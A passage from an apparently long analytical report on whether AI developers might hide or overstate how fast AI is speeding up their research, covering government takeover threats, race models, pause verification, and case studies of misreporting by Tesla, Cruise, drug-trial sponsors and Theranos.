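At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to ban Claude as a security risk, but also to compel its use as a necessity under the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Officials spoke of using Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the law's reach depended on what exactly the government demanded. Requiring Anthropic to supply the existing Claude on new terms would presumably be easier to defend than requiring it to train a different one.

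A government could go further and classify the research, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did with nuclear weapons research. This would be legally awkward, because the US Constitution protects research publications as speech. A government could also merge several companies' work into a single state project, or buy or seize the companies.

The best-known prediction of this kind is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into a year or less. He thinks that as this becomes visible, the national security establishment will conclude that no startup can be trusted with the result, and that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He doubts that the government will literally nationalize the companies. They might instead "voluntarily" join a venture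 with the state and the cloud providers, and the core researchers would move to a secure facility. Aschenbrenner also favours this outcome, because he fears that China would otherwise steal the technology or catch up.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up its research more with each generation. The White House considers nationalizing OpenBrain but at first settles for tighter security. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

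Founders who believe Aschenbrenner's account and want to keep control of their companies have a motive to hide acceleration, because in his account acceleration brings the government in. In the *AI 2027* scenario, however, OpenBrain keeps its best model from the public but demonstrates it to officials, and the company comes out of the consolidation richer. If a government is going to back one company and dismantle the others, each company wants to look like the leader. Fear of takeover could therefore lead a company to overstate its acceleration to the government while saying little in public.

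Hiding acceleration is also a risky way to avoid a government takeover. American developers each employ thousands of people, rent computing power from other large companies and, in several cases, work with the intelligence agencies. If officials learned from one of these sources that a company had hidden a dramatic acceleration, they would have a stronger argument for taking control than the acceleration alone would have given them.

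### Bills that name self-improvement

So far no American law restricts a company because AI is speeding up its research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would come close. It would outlaw AI that surpasses people in all areas and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the list of traits would make existing AI illegal. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

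President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. But companies plan years ahead, and what they write now about self-improvement could matter under a later law. For example, Anthropic's prospectus presents "closing the loop" as a plan, which would be awkward for the company if doing so became a crime.

The effect on disclosure would depend on how a law defined recursive self-improvement. Under the broad definition, which covers any help from a model to its successor, every leading developer would already be breaking the law. Under the narrow one, a company could stay legal by having a person approve decisions that the AI had in effect already made. Under either definition, staff would learn to avoid the term. A limit on the rate of progress would be harder to avoid through careful wording, but it would put companies under more pressure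 to skew the measurements. Anthropic's best guess in August was almost exactly a factor of 2, at a time when the company could largely choose the consequences itself. If the law set a limit of 2, a company would have much stronger reasons to arrive at an estimate just below it, such as 1.9.

### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

A developer might also stay silent for the public's sake, because rivals who learned how fast it was moving might hurry and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that teams in such a race can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

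In their model, each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, the project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case everybody loses.

Suppose two teams each care only about winning without a disaster, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. In equilibrium, a team that knows its own capability c but not its rival's has a c − s chance of winning, where s is its safety level. Its chance of winning without a disaster is s × (c − s), which is highest when s = c/2. When both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. If it went higher, the rival could overtake it by slightly cutting its own safety.

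| What the teams know | How much safety the winner chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

Publicity raises the risk in a close race and lowers it in a lopsided one, and the averages combine these two effects. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.8. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk is 10%. If it learns that its rival is at 1.7, it cuts safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.3, it can take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

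The ranking in the table also depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose instead that capability runs only from 0 to 0.5, and each team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. The risk is then about 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they also know their rival's, so making capabilities public makes the race safer. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know neither, but a company can hardly avoid knowing its own capability.

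*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a more general race, in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but need not guarantee it. Races tend to be more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Information about rivals can again raise or lower the danger, depending on whether it reveals that they are close or far apart, so the model does not support a general rule that secrecy is safer.

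It is unclear which case describes the leading AI companies. They seem to be close in capability, which is the dangerous case. But they can test one another's products within hours of release, so they already know they are close, and a company that hides its rate of acceleration withholds only part of the information about its position. The original model also fixes each team's capability at the start, whereas acceleration makes a lead grow. News of acceleration might persuade a rival either to take more risks now or to accept that it has lost. Most importantly, the teams in the model cannot agree to slow down.

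Rivals who lack information may also imagine something worse than the truth. In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass-producing missiles convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence had forecast hundreds of them, but in September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, it estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers. The error helped start the largest part of the arms race, but it does not explain all of it, because the United States kept building missiles after correcting its estimate. AI companies that boast about their results and hide their methods can lead rivals to overestimate them in a similar way.

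### Why a pause would need openness

Disclosure can also help people agree to slow down. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a verified pause, and Amodei and Pachocki have since gone further, with a call for a slowdown and a proposal for limits on development. People outside the companies can hardly judge such ideas without knowing how fast research is moving. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause partly because of METR's findings.

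Even companies that all want a pause may fail to start one. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 4, racing while its rival pauses at 3, racing together at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will keep the agreement with probability p, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it should pause only if p is above two-thirds. Each would rather pause if the other does, but the race continues because neither can see what the other is doing.

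Verifying compliance with a pause on large training runs looks feasible in principle, since such runs need many thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the records from a sample of chips with the training runs the company had declared. They would also need to track who owned the chips.

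Research acceleration is harder to police because much of it happens in small experiments. At a company that spends its research compute mostly on experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, a ban on final training runs would leave most of the research untouched. Suppose companies stop large training runs for a year while research keeps tripling training efficiency annually. When the pause ends, each company can get three times as much from the same chips, but one that had secretly doubled the pace of its research would get nine times as much. It would come out far ahead without breaking the agreement, and competitors who suspected this would have good reason not to sign.

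A pause that covered research would therefore require inspectors to see roughly what METR saw at Anthropic. METR's visit showed that a company can allow such access without giving its methods to rivals. But Anthropic was free to drop one of METR's checks midway, whereas inspectors would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

### No documented case

No public evidence shows that any developer has hidden research acceleration out of fear of a government takeover, a ban or a race. No leaked memo, court document or named former employee has described such a decision.

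The closest case is Anthropic's redaction of METR's assessment. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers, a reason that is as much about profit as about the race. But the redactions left METR's main conclusion in place. Only the timing suggests a link between Anthropic's vague public estimate in August and the government's return of the company's models six weeks earlier, and Anthropic's later conduct counts against one. In November, while the appeal over the supply-chain designation was unresolved and Casar's proposal was in the news, Anthropic told investors and the public that it had met its acceleration threshold.

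## Self-driving cars: missed promises and withheld footage

Outsiders can seldom compare an AI developer's public claims with what its staff knew, but lawsuits and regulators have made this possible in several cases involving self-driving cars. Companies in that industry also have incentives similar to those of AI developers. They can attract investors and buyers by seeming close to a driverless car, and may lose their permits if they reveal crashes or unfinished software. Tesla overstated what its cars could do, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, left out the worst part of a crash when it briefed officials.

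### Tesla's demonstration video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video in which a Model X seemed to drive itself through California streets. According to the opening text, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

More than six years later, KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story, reported how Tesla had made the video. In a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed an Apple engineer, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, using technology that customers did not have. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

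Elluswamy, who testified only because the dead man's family sued, said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, rather than what customers could buy in 2016. That would have been fair if Tesla had told viewers. The Drive points out that Musk had reportedly assured staff that it would, but the video's opening text was in the present tense. Former employees had described some of this to the New York Times in 2021, but a company can dismiss anonymous accounts more easily than sworn testimony from its own head of software.

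### Musk's deadlines

Musk has also predicted many times when Tesla's cars would drive without supervision.

| Date of prediction | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | In 2018 Tesla's cars still needed a driver's constant attention |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls | Tesla missed the deadline |
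| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June 2025, without supervision | The service opened that month with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | A year later, Tesla served a handful of cities in Texas and Florida |
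| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet known |

Musk often added that regulators might cause delays, and he has kept some narrower promises. In June 2025, a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer. By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without supervision. The technology was real, but it arrived years later and on a much smaller scale than he had predicted.

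These failures don't show that Musk was lying, since a sincere optimist could have made the same predictions. But he has hardly adjusted his predictions in response. In 2019 he expected robotaxis the following year. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he gave his newest prediction 99% confidence. Minutes later he was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi.

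Anyone could check these predictions once the deadline passed by seeing whether the robotaxis carried safety monitors. Musk therefore had less room to declare success than OpenAI, which defined "research intern" only when it announced that it had built one. He could still choose a flattering comparison. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk claimed victory over Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin for one week. Nationally, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

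The missed deadlines have cost Tesla little. In July 2026, its shares fell 9.8% in a day after executives spoke more cautiously about the rollout, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). The fall erased more than $140 billion in market value, but by December the company was worth about $1.68 trillion, more than before the fall. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed an investor lawsuit over the predictions, which Tesla's lawyers had argued were puffery.

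### One product, two descriptions

Tesla sold its software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", but it told California's regulators that Full Self-Driving was only driver assistance. On the standard engineering scale, a person must constantly supervise a Level 2 system, while a system at Level 3 or above does the driving in at least some conditions. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. If the state had classed Tesla's cars as autonomous, the company would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

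Anthropic's two descriptions of Claude in June 2026 at least concerned different models and tasks, while Tesla gave two descriptions of the same product.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took action against Tesla over its advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found two product names misleading. According to the ruling, quoted in Electrek (2026), Tesla had followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about both names for years.

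The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV announced a milder penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the DMV confirmed that it would suspend neither licence. Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Carscoops, 2026).

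Customers have had trouble suing as a group. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order letting California buyers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

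### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then mistook the accident for a side-on collision and tried to pull over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her.

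The next day, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the DMV, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and other officials. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise also showed journalists a shorter clip that ended before the dragging.

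The DMV said it had seen only the first part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full footage, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The omission came out in only about three weeks because several agencies were looking into the same crash and could compare what Cruise had told them.

Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, they concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators in the briefings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says that the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Some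 employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who would brief regulators.

Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the law firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included none from GM, which was also the firm's client. Prosecutors later took a harsher view of a written report that Cruise had sent to NHTSA the day after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. This admission doesn't strictly conflict with the law firm's conclusion, which concerned what Cruise's staff said and showed in meetings. But a reader who relied on the company's own investigation would have formed too favourable a view of Cruise.

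Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. The commercial damage was far greater. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned in November 2023 and that Cruise announced 900 layoffs, about a quarter of its staff, a month later. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the cover-up was probably only one cause. But losing its permit had delayed Cruise and damaged trust in the company while Waymo was expanding.

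### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Each report includes a short account of what happened. For most of a year, according to Electrek, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to black out all of these accounts in the public versions of its reports. NHTSA could still read the accounts, which Tesla labelled confidential business information.

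In 2026 Tesla lifted the redactions on all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault, so Tesla had hidden evidence that was largely in its favour, and anyone who took the redactions as a sign of guilt would have been mostly wrong. But some of the accounts were embarrassing. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the cars crashed while people were driving them remotely. These crashes show that a service Tesla advertised as autonomous sometimes needed a human driver, though they don't count against the software's driving.

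Tesla still blacks out most of the information in its reports on crashes involving driver assistance, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek's journalists match the reports one by one to news coverage of fatal accidents, which they can do because fatal crashes leave other records.

Some of Tesla's crash reports were also late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) identified numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

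### How California counted disengagements

For more than a decade, the most widely quoted measure of self-driving technology was the number of miles a test car drove between "disengagements". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because the test driver must take control immediately for safety.

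The count depended on decisions by the test driver and the company. The driver, alone in the car, first decided whether to take over. The company then decided whether safety had required it, for example by simulating what the car would have done otherwise. Once a year the company sent the DMV the cases that met this test, with the location, the cause, who had initiated each one and the total miles. The DMV published the reports but could not replay every drive to see what a company had left out.

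Suppose test drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles. If the company counts every takeover, it reports one disengagement per 2,000 miles. If it excludes 40 as unnecessary, it reports one per 10,000 miles. In 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a former consultant to Google's self-driving project guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were counting only true safety problems. The regulator, the California DMV, wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the reporting rule that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the rule's own definition.

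A company could also raise its miles per disengagement by choosing easier roads. If its cars disengage once per 10,000 miles on highways and once per 1,000 miles in a city centre, driving 50,000 miles on each will produce 55 disengagements, or one per 1,818 miles. With 90,000 highway miles and 10,000 city miles, the same cars will produce 19, or one per 5,263 miles. The figure nearly triples without any change to the software, and without the company cheating as Volkswagen did in emissions tests.

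Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that the measure led companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. The measure could also penalize progress. Safe Autonomy (2020), a safety engineering blog, pointed out that disengagements will probably rise in the week a company first tests its cars in rain. They may also rise if a company trains its drivers to take over sooner, which makes testing safer.

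Companies sometimes changed their opinion of the measure. Waymo (2019) publicised its improvement from one disengagement per 5,595 miles to one per 11,017. It later wrote that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, as Fenwick recounts. Waymo had an interest in both statements, but its criticism was sound.

The reports also left out much of the driving that mattered most. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports excluded commercial services, tests in other states and any system below Level 3, so they omitted Waymo's paid driverless rides and driving by Tesla's customers. The DMV also warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, although people had used them that way for years.

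The reports were crude, but they contained an early clue about Tesla's video. For October and November 2016, Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous driving and 182 disengagements. That is about one every three miles, too many for a car that drives itself, whatever the exact definition of a disengagement. The DMV published these figures within four months of the video's release.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that replace disengagements with other measures, including system failures, stranded cars and hard braking. The hard braking measure is more difficult to manipulate because the DMV defined it by speed and deceleration. Deciding what counts as a system failure still requires judgement, and companies had lobbied for that measure.

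### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo now publishes a more useful measure, its cars' crash rate per mile compared with that of human drivers. The Waymo rate covers only miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, and the human rate covers surface streets in the same areas and period. Waymo includes crashes that were other people's fault, so it does not have to decide who caused each one.

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

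Waymo has an interest in these results, and a company with worse results might not have published any. But outsiders can check the crashes against the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA, and can dispute its methods. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and includes work with Swiss Re, an insurer with its own records of human drivers' claims.

The comparison still has limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, and researchers must estimate how many. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

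### Who could check, and how long it took

| Claim or omission | What revealed the truth | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 2016 video | Sworn testimony in a lawsuit | More than six years |
| Musk's predictions | The deadline passed | Usually one to three years |
| Tesla's advertising from 2021 | A regulator's case | More than four years |
| Cruise's account of its crash | Full video that the DMV requested after another agency told it about the dragging | Three weeks |
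| Tesla's redacted robotaxi reports | Tesla lifted the redactions | Most of a year |
| Waymo's crash rates | Federal crash reports allow outsiders to check the counts | A few months after each period |

The fastest and slowest cases differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company had evidence. Officials already knew that Cruise's car had hit someone, and the car was on a public street with emergency workers around it. Only Tesla's staff had seen the failed practice runs for its video. Claims about research acceleration are more like Tesla's video, because a company's own staff run the experiments and keep the records.

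Cruise also suffered more because it needed a permit. The DMV could stop its driverless cars within days of seeing the full video, without first proving that anyone had meant to deceive. AI developers don't need a permit to use a model for their own research, so a regulator that found a misleading statement about acceleration would have to bring a slower legal case, as the DMV did against Tesla.

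Research acceleration also lacks a good equivalent of Waymo's human benchmark. Waymo's cars can be compared with the millions of people who drive the same streets without its software, but there is no otherwise identical company doing Anthropic's research without Claude. METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past instead, and much else changed at the company over the same period.

Most importantly, outsiders can see a self-driving car fail more easily than they can see a company's research speed up. A crash on a public road can leave a victim, witnesses, a police report and footage from other people's cameras. If a company's research doubles in pace, the change happens indoors, where passers-by can't see it, and it injures nobody at the time.

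## Drug trials, Theranos and Volkswagen

Drug companies, like AI developers, do most of their research where outsiders can't see it. But before they can sell a drug in the United States, they must give their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore compare the results companies gave the FDA with those published in journals. They have done this for a whole class of drugs, which makes drug trials better evidence about ordinary misreporting than two more famous cases, the blood-testing company Theranos and the carmaker Volkswagen.

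### 74 antidepressant trials

A company that wants to use a trial to win approval must register it with the FDA and say in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it submits the results and the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analyses.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals. They got the reviews for eight of the drugs from colleagues, who had obtained them through freedom of information requests.

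| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as favourable to the drug. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

All 11 trials in the fourth column had failed on the outcome the company named in advance. Their articles presented a different, positive result as if it had been the main one, and nine left out the original outcome. Such an article can mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct.

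Turner and colleagues also measured how much larger the drugs' effects appeared in journals than in the FDA's data. Their measure was effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Unpublished trials explain a bit more than half of the overall inflation. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the others added about 0.06, and favourable reporting of the published trials added another 0.04.

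All 12 drugs still beat the placebo. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals have long preferred positive results. Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the rest stay in researchers' drawers.

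A careful reader might have suspected the problem from the journals alone. The median published trial had 153 patients. If half of them took the drug and its true effect was 0.41, about 72% of such trials should have succeeded, so the published success rate of 94% was suspiciously high. With a true effect of 0.31, about half should have succeeded, which is what the FDA found. But the reader could not have worked out from this which trials were missing, and Turner and colleagues knew of no statistical test that reliably detects selective reporting or rules it out.

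### The newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%) as failures. The new study put that share at 11% for the older drugs.

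Six of the remaining trials never appeared in a journal. The makers of desvenlafaxine combined two more failed trials in a single article and handled dropouts differently than originally planned, which made the combined result positive.

Reporting varied a lot between the drugs. Journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs. For vilazodone, the journals contained two trials, both positive, while the FDA had seven, five of them negative. The published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data.

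Across the four drugs, publication raised the apparent effect from 0.24 to 0.29, half the increase found for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this method leaves out many of the failures that companies might want to hide.

### Committing to a measure in advance

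The rules on registering trials had changed between the two groups of drugs. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for most drug and medical device trials after the earliest phase. It also required the organisation responsible for a trial to post the results, normally within a year of the trial's completion. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role in the improvement, though much of it might have happened anyway because of lawsuits and bad publicity.

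Registration makes a trial's existence public, so outsiders can notice if the company never publishes the results. It also commits the company to a main measure before anyone knows the result. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, and a trial tracks ten unrelated measures. At least one measure will look positive in about 40% of such trials (1 − 0.95^10). A company that chooses its main measure afterwards can report a success in all of those trials, compared with only 5% of trials if it has to choose beforehand.

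Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of the 30 large, US government-funded heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Registration is a likely reason, because researchers had to name their main outcome in advance and could no longer pick the one that came out best. Ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which may have left new treatments less to add.

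Researchers can still switch outcomes after registering a trial. According to *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology journals had a major mismatch between the registered main outcome and the published one. The most common mismatch was in when the outcome was measured. But anyone can now find such a switch by comparing the public registry entry with the published article, whereas Turner needed the FDA's files.

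AI developers have made no comparable commitment on research acceleration. Rules like those of a trial registry would have required OpenAI to define "research intern" before declaring that it had built one.

### How many sponsors comply

In March 2026, the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had posted no results. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not say which years it had examined. Sponsors that do post results are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average wait for results exceeded the one-year limit for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

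The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, but it has hardly used its powers. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. By 2022, uncollected theoretical penalties exceeded $5 billion. The agency has also refused a petition to impose fines, although it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October it sent letters to two more companies, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

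The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on a law blog, attribute missing results to missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Figures from France support their explanation. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that among trials completed there in 2021, 69% of those run by private organisations had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of those run by public ones. Public hospitals have much less money at stake in a drug's success, so a desire to hide bad results can't explain most of their failure to report. The 31% of private trials without results could still be mostly failures, so the figures don't rule out suppression by companies.

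The law seems to have some effect even without fines. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of one type of diabetes drug, found that 110 of the 124 completed trials covered by the law (about 89%) had posted results, compared with about a quarter of the other completed trials.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Between late 2013 and 2015 the company raised more than $700 million from investors, who believed its portable analyser could perform a full range of tests.

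Theranos offered more than 200 blood tests, and its earlier analyzer could perform about 12 of them, according to a complaint that the SEC (2018) filed against the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani. The company ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines, which its engineers had altered to accept small samples. It ran the rest on the same kind of equipment that other laboratories used, or sent them to outside laboratories. It never used its newer device, the miniLab, for patients in its own laboratory.

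Theranos had been making such claims for years. In 2010, Holmes and Balwani told a pharmacy chain (apparently Walgreens, according to the Los Angeles Times, 2018) that the miniLab could do about 90% of what a large central laboratory did. In summer 2013, the chain's executives gave blood at a demonstration in a room full of Theranos devices, but staff secretly ran some of the tests on the altered machines. Theranos also told investors that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its operations brought in little more than $100,000, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

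Theranos protected these claims through secrecy, even inside the company. Balwani had laboratory staff use code names for the outside machines in the company's records so that other employees would not know about them. Theranos published almost no data that other scientists could check, saying it had to protect its inventions from larger competitors.

Theranos's exaggerated claims made its secrecy look sensible, because a company with a revolutionary analyser would have good reason to hide how it worked. The secrecy then kept investors from learning that the claims were false. Outsiders face a similar problem when an AI company credits a jump in capability to a method it won't describe, although the method may well be real.

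Outsiders could check whether Theranos's analyser worked without opening it. In July 2015, researchers from Mount Sinai in New York sent 60 healthy adults to be tested by both Theranos and two ordinary laboratory companies. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other two companies did. A company can therefore have a good reason to keep its method secret but no good reason to stop others from testing its results.

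Former Theranos employees exposed the fraud by talking to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, who published his first article in October 2015. One of them, Tyler Shultz, had already complained to a state regulator, and the company's lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets. Federal inspectors then found serious problems in the company's California laboratory. Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018, paying $500,000 and giving up voting control of the company without admitting or denying the charges. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

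### Volkswagen

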